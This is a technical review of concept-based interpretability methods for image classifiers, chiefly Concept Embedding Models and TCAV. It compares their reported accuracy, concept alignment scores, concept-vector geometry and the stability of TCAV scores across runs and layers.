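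CEM needs fewer concepts than a scalar CBM to stay accurate. With labels for a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts, it identified the species correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% when all 112 were labeled. But users can correct only the concepts that had labels.

CEM also treats concepts as separate yes-or-no properties. A photograph that contains carrots also contains vegetables, but nothing in the architecture connects the two concepts. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) calls this a major limitation because a designer who wants both broad and narrow concepts has to label all of them.

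The most contested assumption behind CEM is that supervising a vector with a concept label makes the whole vector represent that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that, unlike in a hybrid CBM, all the information for the task passes through concepts, because the concept labels supervise each entire embedding. Yet the concept error depends on only one number per concept, the probability p. Any pair of vectors that gives the right p satisfies it, so training to reduce the task error can change everything else in them. In the bird experiments, the network also computed all 112 pairs of vectors from the same 16 numbers in h, so information about beaks could easily enter the embedding for wings. Parisini and colleagues regard leakage of task information as part of CEM's design.

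### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEM with Boolean, Fuzzy and hybrid CBMs and with a network that had no concept labels. They trained each model five times per task and gave the hybrid CBM a bottleneck as wide as CEM's. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Task | No concepts | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
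| Exactly one of two concepts | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The main text of the CEM paper reports gains in task accuracy of up to 45 percentage points over scalar CBMs on the Dot task and 5 points over the network without concepts on CelebA. The average gains in the appendix are about 49 and 3.8 points. All the models predicted the concepts about equally well.

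In the Dot task, each example consists of two arrows drawn at random on a plane, and the model receives their sum and difference. The first concept is whether the first arrow points broadly towards (1, 1), meaning that the arrow's dot product with (1, 1) is positive. The second is whether the second arrow points broadly towards (−1, −1). The answer is "yes" if the two arrows point broadly in the same direction.

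The pair of arrows (2, 1) and (1, −3) satisfies both concepts, and so does the pair (3, −1) and (1, −3). Their dot products are −1 and 6, so the answer is "no" for the first pair and "yes" for the second. True-or-false concepts can't distinguish the two pairs, but CEM's embeddings can carry the information about direction needed to do so.

However, the size of the 49-point gap is somewhat misleading, because more than half of it comes from the simple label predictor and the rest from information that the concepts lack. For randomly drawn arrows, the answer is "yes" three times in four when exactly one concept holds, and one time in four otherwise. A label predictor given the true concept labels could therefore reach 75% accuracy, but only if it can tell whether exactly one concept holds, which a linear layer can't do.

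The trigonometry task shows that a scalar bottleneck can sometimes carry enough information. Each concept gives the sign of a hidden number, and the task is to predict whether the first two numbers have a positive sum. Their signs determine the answer only when they match, which limits accuracy from signs alone to about 75%, close to the Boolean CBM's result. The Fuzzy CBM matched CEM because its probabilities could also indicate how far a number was from zero.

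CEM's 99.2% accuracy on the first task implies that at least one concept's embedding contained information about the other concept. If each embedding had depended only on its own concept, the linear label predictor would have failed, as it does in a scalar CBM.

On the real photographs, CEM was clearly more accurate than the network without concepts. The concept labels may have helped by splitting a hard task into parts, since on CelebA the models learned six of the eight attributes separately from these labels. CEM's advantage over the hybrid CBM is much less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both photograph tasks, and with only 28 bird concepts the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 77.2% to CEM's 76.8%. In the 2022 results, CEM's response to corrections is a stronger reason than its accuracy to prefer it to a hybrid CBM.

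CEM did not need large embeddings. Its accuracy was roughly stable once each embedding had 8 to 16 numbers. With only two numbers per concept, CEM was less accurate on the bird dataset than the network without concepts, but by less than 1.5 points.

How CEM compares with networks that have no concepts depends heavily on the network chosen. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained CBM had already reached 80.1% on the same birds in 2020, using a different image network. In more recent tests by Hill and colleagues, CEM reached 76% on the birds and the network without concepts reached 80%. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested a later variant of CEM in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. It reached 75.9% on the birds, compared with 70.8% for a jointly trained scalar CBM and 91.9% for a network without concepts. CEM often comes close to an ordinary network, but these results don't support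 the claim that it has removed the trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

CEM's advantage over scalar CBMs has held up better, though its size varies by task. Hill and colleagues compared the two on six datasets. CEM scored 69 percentage points higher on a task built from handwritten digits (92% to 23%), 11 points higher on the bird dataset and 2 points higher on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Both scored 66% on computer-generated pictures of kitchens.

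### Information about unlabelled concepts

CEM's embeddings can also help predict concepts that had no labels during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM on 28 bird concepts, then fitted a linear classifier to the whole bottleneck for each of the other 84. The classifiers were 94.33% accurate with CEM's bottleneck and 91.83% accurate with the hybrid's. The researchers concluded that CEM's representations are considerably more interpretable.

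That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Most of the concepts are absent from any given bird, because they form 28 groups of largely exclusive options such as wing colours. A classifier that always answered "absent" would therefore be right about three-quarters of the time or more. All birds of a species also have the same concept labels in this dataset, so any bottleneck that identifies the species reveals the held-out concepts too. Species information can't easily explain CEM's lead over the hybrid, which was slightly better at naming species. But the result mainly shows that CEM's bottleneck contains a lot of information, which doesn't establish whether a person can interpret the vectors.

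The model may also make little use of such information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a test on pictures of artificial robots in which the models had no label for foot shape. For robots with types of foot that CEM had not seen in training, a classifier fitted to their embeddings recovered the shape with 99% accuracy. A classifier fitted to the embeddings of familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar robots could not reliably use.

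In their 2022 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found structure within single concepts. They plotted the embeddings for "has white wings" with t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map where similar vectors tend to lie close together. Birds with white wings formed one cluster and other birds another. Each cluster contained smaller groups, and the nearest neighbours of the few photographs they checked were mostly birds of the same species. The embedding for white wings therefore also reflected the bird's species.

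Hill and colleagues later used this kind of structure to find narrower concepts. They take the embeddings of all photographs in which CEM predicts a concept to be present, and train a sparse autoencoder on them, which is a network that describes each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a candidate sub-concept. For example, one feature of the "contains vegetables" embeddings may respond to onions and another to carrots. Hill and colleagues repeat the procedure for photographs in which the concept is absent, and then train a new model with the sub-concepts as additional labels.

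The sub-concepts were tested by matching them with labels withheld from CEM. The new model predicted the matched sub-concepts with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on five datasets, while a similar model without the discovered labels scored between 0.73 and 0.88. These averages leave out any sub-concept that did not match a withheld label well enough, so they don't show how many sub-concepts were meaningless.

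In one study, 20 people judged sub-concepts that had been found on ImageNet and named automatically. They accepted the name as an example of the broader concept, or as the same thing, 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that a photograph showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random photographs. Many of the discovered concepts made sense to people, but a large share of their labels did not. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extended the method to hierarchies with several levels.

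### The concept alignment score

Accuracy is harder to define for a concept represented by a vector than for one represented by a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore introduced the concept alignment score, which measures whether photographs with similar vectors have the same concept label.

To calculate it for "has white wings", they sort the test photographs into clusters according to their vectors for that concept. They then calculate how homogeneous the clusters are:

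homogeneity = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C)

H(C) is the entropy of the concept labels, a measure of how uncertain the label of a randomly chosen photograph is. H(C | Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the photograph's cluster is known. The concept alignment score averages homogeneity over all concepts and many cluster counts, from two up to about the number of photographs.

If four of eight photographs show white wings and two clusters separate these from the other four, the homogeneity is 1. If instead one cluster has three white-winged birds and one other, and the second has one white-winged bird and three others, about 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the homogeneity is 0.19.

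If each photograph is in its own cluster, every cluster is pure and the homogeneity is 1, even if the vectors have nothing to do with wings. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) pairs homogeneity with a second measure, parsimony, which falls as a clustering splits each class into more pieces. The concept alignment score has no similar penalty. Its average includes clusterings with many clusters, so even an uninformative representation scores above zero.

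These were the average scores, multiplied by 100:

| Task | No concepts | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

CEM has the highest average in each row. On the bird dataset, the network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than both scalar CBMs. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but the scalar CBMs should have scored much higher than that network on a measure of alignment with concepts.

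Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this happened because some concepts occur only in certain species. A network trained to name species groups birds by species, so the birds in each group also share the same concepts. A representation that grouped the birds perfectly by species would score perfectly on every concept, even if it had no separate representation of wings. CEM's own lead on the birds may partly reflect how strongly its embeddings group by species.

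The comparison with hybrid CBMs has a separate problem. The researchers gave each concept a vector by combining its labelled unit with all the free units. On the Dot task, this vector has one labelled number among 255, so the free units can easily dominate the clustering. The hybrid's low score on that task is therefore weak evidence of how well its labelled unit represents the concept.

Galliamov and colleagues object that the score is tuned to CEM, but this is overstated, since the 2022 paper also applied it to scalar CBMs using their logits. They also object, correctly, that the score does not measure whether correcting the concepts improves the answer. Nor does it show whether an embedding contains only information about its concept. Vectors that separate white wings from other wings can score well no matter how much other information they contain.

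### The information plane

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried to explain why vectors are more accurate than single numbers. They used the information plane, a graph that tracks two quantities during training: I(X; Ĉ), the mutual information between the input and the concept representations, and I(Ĉ; Y), the mutual information between those representations and the answer. They expected scalar bottlenecks to discard information about the input, including some that the task needs, and embeddings to preserve it.

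The graphs matched this expectation. In CEM and the hybrid CBM, information about the input rose throughout training, while the scalar CBMs tended to lose some of it. But the network without concepts also tended to lose information about the input, and it still reached 97.6% on the Dot task. Losing input information doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because a network can discard what the task doesn't need.

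The measurements are also rough. A trained network always gives the same vector for the same photograph, so with exact continuous values the estimated information would be infinite. The researchers added random noise to make it finite, and used more noise for wider bottlenecks. Comparisons between a bottleneck of 112 numbers and one of 1,792 therefore depend partly on how much noise they added.

Galliamov and colleagues, by contrast, treat the steady rise in CEM's information about the input as a fault. They trained several models, including the later variant of CEM, with a penalty that discourages concept representations from keeping information about the input. The variant's accuracy on the birds rose from 75.9% to between 77.3% and 77.8%, depending on the form of the penalty. It should have fallen if CEM's accuracy depended on preserving as much of the input as possible. The researchers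 agree with the 2022 paper that ordinary CBMs discard too much, but their results suggest that a concept representation needs to keep only the information that helps to predict the answer.

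## What a concept vector represents in each method

TCAV and CEM can both represent a concept such as "has white wings" as a vector. TCAV's vector, called a CAV, is a direction in a network's activations, while CEM computes a new point, called a concept embedding, for every photograph.

### A fixed direction and a changing point

A CAV represents one concept at one layer. It is the same for every photograph, whatever colour the bird's wings are, so on its own it gives no information about any particular bird.

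All the CAVs at one layer are directions in the same space, so the angle between two of them measures how similar they are. Related concepts often have similar CAVs, and Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair. CAVs from different layers can't be compared this way, because their entries refer to different activations.

CEM gives each concept its own embedding space. The label predictor uses separate weights for the "white wings" embedding and the "hooked beak" embedding. The architecture doesn't require the first number in each embedding to mean the same thing.

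| | CAV | Concept embedding |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A direction | A point |
| How many there are | One per concept and layer | One per concept and photograph |
| Where it lies | A space shared by all concepts at that layer | A separate space for each concept |
| When it is learned | After the network's training | CEM learns during training how to compute it |
| Whether the prediction depends on it | No | Yes |

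The individual numbers in an embedding have no names, but with a linear label predictor, anyone can still calculate how much a concept as a whole affects a class score for a given photograph. In the lecture slides *Concept-based Explainable AI*, Ciravegna, who co-wrote the CEM paper, describes CBM as interpretable and CEM as non-interpretable. That description is fair for the separate numbers.

### How each vector relates to a class score

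In CEM, each concept contributes w · ĉ to a species' score, where w is the list of weights that the label predictor gives to the numbers in that concept's embedding. Rearranging the formula for the embedding gives

ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻ = c⁻ + p · (c⁺ − c⁻)

If c⁺ and c⁻ stay fixed, the species' score therefore changes with p at the rate

w · (c⁺ − c⁻)

In the earlier white-wing example, w was (2, 1), c⁺ was (1.0, 0.2) and c⁻ was (−0.4, 0.6). The difference c⁺ − c⁻ is (1.4, −0.4), so the rate is 2 × 1.4 − 0.4 = 2.4. This matches the increase in the concept's contribution to the score found earlier, from −0.2 at p = 0 to 2.2 at p = 1.

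A second photograph might have c⁺ = (0.3, 0.9) and c⁻ = (0.5, 0.1). The difference is (−0.2, 0.8) and the rate is 0.4. The concept, the species and the weights are the same, but white wings affect the score one sixth as much as in the first photograph. For a third photograph, the rate could be negative. In the equivalent scalar CBM, the rate would be the same for all three photographs.

Like CEM's rate, TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, ∇h(a) · v, is a gradient multiplied by a concept direction. In CEM, the gradient of the species' score with respect to the embedding is w. TCAV's sensitivities differ between photographs only because the gradient changes, since v is fixed, whereas CEM's rates differ because the direction c⁺ − c⁻ changes while w stays fixed.

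The rate in CEM also has a natural scale, which TCAV's sensitivity lacks. The score is a linear function of p, and p runs from 0 to 1, so a rate of 2.4 means the score rises by exactly 2.4 when a person switches the concept from absent to present.

However, the formula holds c⁺ and c⁻ fixed. If the bird's wings had been white, the photograph would have been different, and CEM would have computed different vectors from it. The rate therefore describes the effect of correcting p, not the effect of different wings. TCAV has a similar problem, because it moves activations along a CAV without changing the image. RandInt reduces the problem somewhat for CEM by training the label predictor on corrected values of p, whereas an ordinary network has not been trained on activations moved along a CAV.

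The formula also assumes a linear label predictor, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used in their experiments. With a deeper predictor, w would become a gradient that varies between photographs, and the rate could change as p changes.

### When a concept has no single direction

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows that TCAV's linear assumption can fail even in a network that classifies perfectly. Its example has four classes: tigers, zebras, lions and cows.

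Suppose a layer has two activations and places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so a linear final layer can name all four. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Going from lion to tiger adds 2 to the second activation, and going from cow to zebra subtracts 2. These changes cancel, so the average of the striped animals minus the average of the plain ones is (0, 0), which has no direction.

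A linear classifier would perform poorly on stripes here, although the layer keeps striped and plain animals in separate clusters.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region, the part of the activation space where the concept is mostly present. They find it with a support vector machine that measures the similarity of two points by the distance between them, so its boundary can curve. The region can also have separate parts, such as one around tigers and another around zebras. The method assumes that points close together in a crowded part of the space usually have the same concept label, present or absent.

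"Concept Activation Regions" tested its method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The regions identified concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than the linear classifiers used to find CAVs, especially in later layers. In the layer before the output, the regions' average accuracy for the 112 bird concepts was about 93%. A network can therefore encode many concepts that a CAV represents badly.

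A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so the usual TCAV score is not available. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead calculate a TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of each class's images that have the concept according to human labels. These were the correlations:

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
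| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV also linked American crows with yellow wings, which they don't have. This benchmark favours TCAR because TCAR directly estimates the share of images that have the concept, while TCAV is meant to measure how a concept affects the class score. If every photograph of a cow shows grass, "grass" could have a TCAR score near 1 for cows even if grass has no effect on the network's predictions. The correlations are good evidence that regions detect concepts more reliably, but they don't show which method better measures a concept's influence.

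In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe how to recover sensitivities. They define the concept density at a point as its average closeness to examples with the concept minus its average closeness to examples without it. The gradient of this density is a local concept vector, which points towards where the concept is more common. In the example above, the local vectors for stripes at the lion and at the cow would point in opposite directions. The sensitivity for each image is the dot product of its local vector and the gradient of the class score.

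If closeness is the dot product of two activation vectors, the local vector is the same for every input and is the simplest kind of CAV, the difference between two average activation vectors. With other measures of closeness, the vector depends on the input, as c⁺ − c⁻ does in CEM, but the method still leaves the network unchanged.

### Reading concepts from a network that never learned them

Curved boundaries help when a network encodes a concept in a complicated way, but they can't recover information the network has discarded. CBM and CEM address both problems by training the network to predict the concept. In the animal example, training CEM with labels for "striped" would tend to produce a high p for tigers and zebras, though their c⁺ vectors could still differ.

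Koh and colleagues measured how much concept training helps on their knee x-ray task. They fitted linear models to an ordinary network's activations to predict ten clinical concepts, such as joint space narrowing. These linear models had a typical error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the independent and sequential CBMs and 0.54 for the joint one. They had rescaled each concept to have a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The linear models therefore explained roughly 54% of the variation in the concepts, and the best CBMs about 72%.

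This experiment was fair to the ordinary network because Koh and colleagues tried several of its layers and reported the best result. They tested only one layer on the birds, so the larger gap there may partly reflect the choice of layer. On the x-rays, they also tested a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to learn interpretable features without concept labels. Its error was also 0.68.

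Ciravegna reproduces the x-ray figures with the label "TCAV [Probe]" and concludes that only explicit training can ensure that a model represents all the concepts. The label is misleading because the experiment, like the one on birds, did not involve TCAV scores. The results are only indirect evidence for CEM, since the concept-trained models were scalar CBMs. But CEM predicted concepts about as accurately as scalar CBMs in the 2022 experiments, so it likely has a similar advantage.

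### Concept cones

Several concept directions can also define a region together. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines a concept cone as all the weighted sums of a set of concept directions, where each weight is zero or more. The weights can't be negative because they represent how strongly each concept is present.

For example, the cone formed by the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is the wedge between them. The vector (0.8, 0.4) lies inside it because it is half of the first direction plus half of the second. The vector (0, 1) lies outside because it would require a negative multiple, −0.75, of the first direction.

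Rocchi and colleagues use cones to compare the concepts in CBMs with the features that sparse autoencoders find without labels. They do not compare TCAV with CEM. CAVs would fit their framework easily, since each is a fixed direction in a layer's activations. CEM fits less well. Its embedding for one photograph combines c⁺ and c⁻ with non-negative weights, but both vectors change with the next photograph, so they do not define a fixed cone.

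Their experiments also show that directions can score well on a geometric measure without being meaningful. One such measure, coverage, is roughly the share of a CBM's concept directions that an autoencoder's cone can reproduce. In a standard image network tested on birds, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 25%, while one with random directions had 65%. On ImageNet, the figures were 17% and 87%. Rocchi and colleagues attribute the high random scores to a lack of learned structure. Random directions can spread widely enough for their cone to reproduce many vectors, even if the directions represent nothing.

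The trained autoencoder did better than the random one in a comparison of behaviour on actual photographs. On birds, its features explained 96% of the variation in the CBM's concept values, compared with 85% for the random one. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 32%. Two sets of vectors can therefore match geometrically without representing the same concepts.

### Comparing concepts by the distances between their vectors

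*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) includes a rare direct comparison of TCAV and CEM vectors. It tests whether related concepts, such as "grey wings" and "grey tail", have similar vectors, as one might expect. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original CEM paper.

TCAV already provides one vector per concept, but CEM provides one per photograph. For each concept, Raman and colleagues therefore averaged CEM's embeddings over all the training photographs in which the concept was present:

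v = (sum of ĉ over those photographs) / (number of those photographs)

An appendix to the paper describes using the "positive embeddings" instead, which seems to mean c⁺. The two versions are almost the same when CEM's predicted probability p is close to 1, because ĉ is then close to c⁺.

They then listed each concept's nearest neighbours, using one neighbour for a dataset of coloured digits and three for the other datasets. Four measures compare these lists, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

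- **Stability** is the overlap between the lists from two training runs with different random seeds.
- **Robustness** is the overlap after small changes to the data, in which the researchers added noise to the images and flipped 1% of the concept labels.
- **Responsiveness** is how much the lists change when random pixels and labels replace the data.
- **Faithfulness** is the overlap with lists based on how each concept affects the predicted classes.

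In the simplest test, each of ten digits always had its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of the "digit 2" vector should have been the vector for that digit's colour. The nearest neighbour was the correct partner for 100% of concepts with TCAV vectors and 87% ± 19% with CEM vectors.

The other datasets were bird photographs, simple computer-generated shapes (dSprites) and chest x-rays (CheXpert). In this table, the first figure in each cell is for TCAV and the second is for CEM:

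| Dataset | Stability | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.12 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Birds | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Shapes | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| Chest x-rays | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.21 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.41 |

The stability scores for birds are close to chance. Each bird concept has 111 possible neighbours, so two random lists of three neighbours would overlap by about 0.03 on average. For the 13 chest x-ray concepts, chance would give 0.25, which is close to TCAV's score and well below CEM's. Both methods scored 0.98 or more for responsiveness on the birds, but this means little when the neighbours change with every training run.

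For comparison, the researchers gave each concept a "label vector" with one entry per training photograph, set to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. These vectors had a stability of 1.00 on every dataset and a faithfulness of 0.73 on the bird dataset. The concept labels therefore contained consistent relationships that neither TCAV's nor CEM's vectors reproduced.

### What the comparison can and cannot establish

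TCAV's perfect score on the coloured digits is weaker evidence than it looks. If every 2 has the same colour and no other digit has it, the examples of "digit 2" and of that colour are the same images. Two classifiers trained on almost the same examples will find almost the same direction, whatever the network has learned. TCAV's robustness score of 0.12 fits this explanation because flipping labels made the two sets of examples slightly different, although the added noise may also have contributed.

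CEM's lower score is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Its training error barely constrains how the numbers in one concept's embedding relate to those in another's. Suppose the scoring function ignores the second number in each vector, and the average embeddings for "digit 2" and its colour are both (0.8, 0.3). If we multiply the second number in the colour's c⁺ and c⁻ by ten and divide the label predictor's weights for that number by ten, every concept probability and class score stays the same, and so does the training error. But the colour's average embedding becomes (0.8, 3.0), and the distance between the two concepts grows from 0 to 2.7.

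The distances are not completely arbitrary in practice, since CEM matched 87% of the digits and colours and guessing would match only about 5%. All concepts share the scoring function and the image vector h, which may lead concepts with identical labels to have similar embeddings. CEM's range of ± 19 points includes 100%, so the experiment does not clearly show that CEM did worse than TCAV.

Averaging also removes CEM's dependence on the input, the feature that most distinguishes it from TCAV. In the earlier example, white wings had a rate of 2.4 in one photograph and 0.4 in the other. Averaging the two c⁺ vectors gives (0.65, 0.55), which describes neither photograph. The average also leaves out c⁻, although the concept's effect depends on c⁺ − c⁻. The average of that difference would be a closer equivalent of a CAV.

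The two sets of vectors also came from separately trained models, with the CAVs taken from VGG16, an ordinary image network. Raman and colleagues used only three randomly chosen reference concepts to fit the CAVs, and CAVs can vary considerably with the comparison examples. The low TCAV scores may therefore partly reflect this set-up.

The label vectors also capture only whether two concepts tend to occur together. Kim and colleagues, however, expected similar CAVs for brown and black hair, which rarely do. Likewise, "white wings" and "grey wings" both describe wing colour, but a bird labelled with one will usually not have the other. A method could represent this similarity in meaning well and still disagree with the label vectors.

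Even so, the instability is a problem for anyone using these vectors to learn how concepts are related. If the neighbours on the bird dataset change almost completely between training runs, they aren't evidence of any lasting relationship. This doesn't show that CEM's predictions or TCAV's scores are equally unstable, because neither depends on which concepts are neighbours.

### Using neighbouring concepts to fill in missing values

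Raman and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could make concept interventions more effective. When a person supplies the true values of some concepts, their algorithm estimates the others as follows:

1. For each concept the person has not checked, find the most similar concepts among those they have.
2. Average the true values of those similar concepts.
3. Combine this average with the model's own prediction, according to how similar the concepts are.
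4. Give the resulting values to the label predictor.

Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that a bird has white wings and a white head but no hooked beak. If "white wings" and "white head" are the nearest neighbours of "white tail", their average value is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, which suggests that the tail is white. If the nearest neighbours are instead "hooked beak" and "white head", the average is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether the tail is white.

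The researchers tried the algorithm on a CEM with a two-layer label predictor. On the bird data, label vectors improved accuracy when the person had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. A model trained for 50 passes through the data with this help did better than one trained for 100 passes without it. TCAV and CEM vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10% compared with ordinary interventions, which leave unchecked concepts as the model predicted them.

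This tests whether similar vectors identify concepts that occur together, which suits label vectors especially well. Raman and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the similarity between label vectors approaches the rate at which the concepts occur together. If the vectors for "white wings" and "grey wings" were similar, the algorithm would copy a value of 1 from one colour to the other, which would usually be wrong. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from similarities that are meaningful but unsuitable for filling in missing concepts. Counting how often concepts occur together in the training labels avoids this problem and doesn't require either method's vectors.

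## How far TCAV scores can be trusted

A TCAV score depends on the random photographs the user draws, the layer they test and the examples they choose for the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that someone could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so draw contradictory conclusions about the same network. More computation can reduce this variation, but it can't correct a CAV that represents the wrong concept, which may give the same high score every time.

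### Random examples and the computing budget

Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and varied only the random ones, because labelled examples of a concept are scarce and random examples are plentiful. They proved that the variance of a CAV, summed over its entries, falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments, with N between 10 and 300, confirmed this for models that process images, tables, text, or images and text together.

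An image's conceptual sensitivity becomes more stable at the same rate, but the TCAV score often doesn't. In most of the reported experiments, its variance stayed about the same as N grew. This happens because the score counts only whether each image's sensitivity is positive. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, the estimate falls just above zero about half the time and just below it otherwise, however precise the CAV becomes. These borderline images all depend on the same CAV, so many of their estimates can change sign together.

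Averaging the TCAV score over s separate runs divides its variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed number of random photographs into many runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score. For a stable CAV, for example to edit a model, they recommend using all the photographs in a single run.

Schnoor and colleagues, who proposed the smoothed α-TCAV score, dispute the first recommendation. Splitting the budget makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In their model, a sensitivity estimated from n examples follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. The chance that it is positive is then Φ(√n · μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one image and a budget of 400 examples, the model gives these results:

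| True sensitivity | One CAV from 400 examples | Average of four CAVs from 100 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average 0.50, variance 0.25 | Average 0.50, variance 0.06 |
| Slightly positive (μ = 0.1σ) | Average 0.98, variance 0.02 | Average 0.84, variance 0.03 |

Splitting the budget across several CAVs helps a lot when the concept is neutral. When the concept has a weak but real effect, a single CAV gives a score that is closer to the correct value of 1 and slightly less variable. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use the whole budget for one CAV and smooth the count. They calculate that a smoothed score has roughly a third less variance than a multi-run score with the same average. For the unsmoothed score, several runs are still safer because users don't know in advance which concepts are neutral.

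### Difference-of-means CAVs

The method for computing the CAV also affects its stability. A support vector machine places its boundary according to the examples closest to it, so a few unusual random photographs can change the CAV's direction. Taking the difference between the two sets' average activations gives every photograph in a set equal weight. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this difference-of-means CAV was the least variable for any given amount of computing time.

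Several methods with different names find this direction. *FastCAV*, for example, subtracts the average of all the photographs from the concept average. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the two sets are the same size, the result is half the difference of means.

In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues compared difference-of-means CAVs with CAVs from support vector machines. The difference of means gave less variable TCAV scores in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. In one late layer of a network that classifies hair colour, the "necktie" concept had an average score of 0.45 with a support vector machine, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across runs. With the difference of means, every run gave a score of 1.

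A stable CAV can still be wrong, because a difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of photographs, even accidental differences such as the fabric in the earlier example.

### Disagreement between layers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied CAVs from different layers in *Explaining Explainability*. They call two CAVs consistent if moving the earlier layer's activations along the first CAV always has the same effect on the later layer's activations as moving those directly along the second.

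Consistent CAVs are almost impossible in ordinary networks. Suppose the layer in between replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single step at the later layer matches both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent CAVs exist only if the function between the layers is linear, plus a part that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. When they searched directly for the best-matching vector in a real network, some mismatch always remained.

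To find out how this affects TCAV scores, the researchers created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images. Each image contains several objects, and the researchers control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. They also define the classes, such as "contains a striped triangle". A network can classify these images accurately only if it uses the right concepts, so the researchers know which concepts should matter.

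For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another. The classifiers used to find the shape CAVs were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so poor concept detection doesn't explain the contradiction. In a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

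Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree about the direction of a concept's influence, using a score that is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. The average score was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet, but at least a quarter of them disagreed with the rest (a score of 0.5 or less) in 23% and 14% of cases.

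TCAV scores for the same concept can disagree between layers, possibly because different layers represent different aspects of the concept. If so, the tests measure different things, and more runs at each layer won't make the scores agree. One recommendation is to test several layers and treat contradictory results as inconclusive.

### Why the last hidden layer gives only 0 or 1

In many image networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant:

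h(a) = w · a + b

Substituting this into the definition of conceptual sensitivity gives

S = lim(ε→0) [w · (a + εv) + b − (w · a + b)] / ε = w · v

The image's activations a cancel out, so every image has the same sensitivity, w · v. If w · v is positive, every image counts toward the TCAV score, which is then 1. Otherwise, no image counts and the score is 0.

In the raven example from the first section, w was (2, −1, 0.5). The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives a sensitivity of 1.6 for every photograph, so its score is 1. A direction with a sensitivity of 0.001 would also score 1.

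At this layer, a score between 0 and 1 can come only from averaging over runs. An average of 0.6 over 30 runs means that 18 of the 30 CAVs had a positive dot product with w, not that the concept raises the class score for 60% of the images. The average can be calculated without any images of the class.

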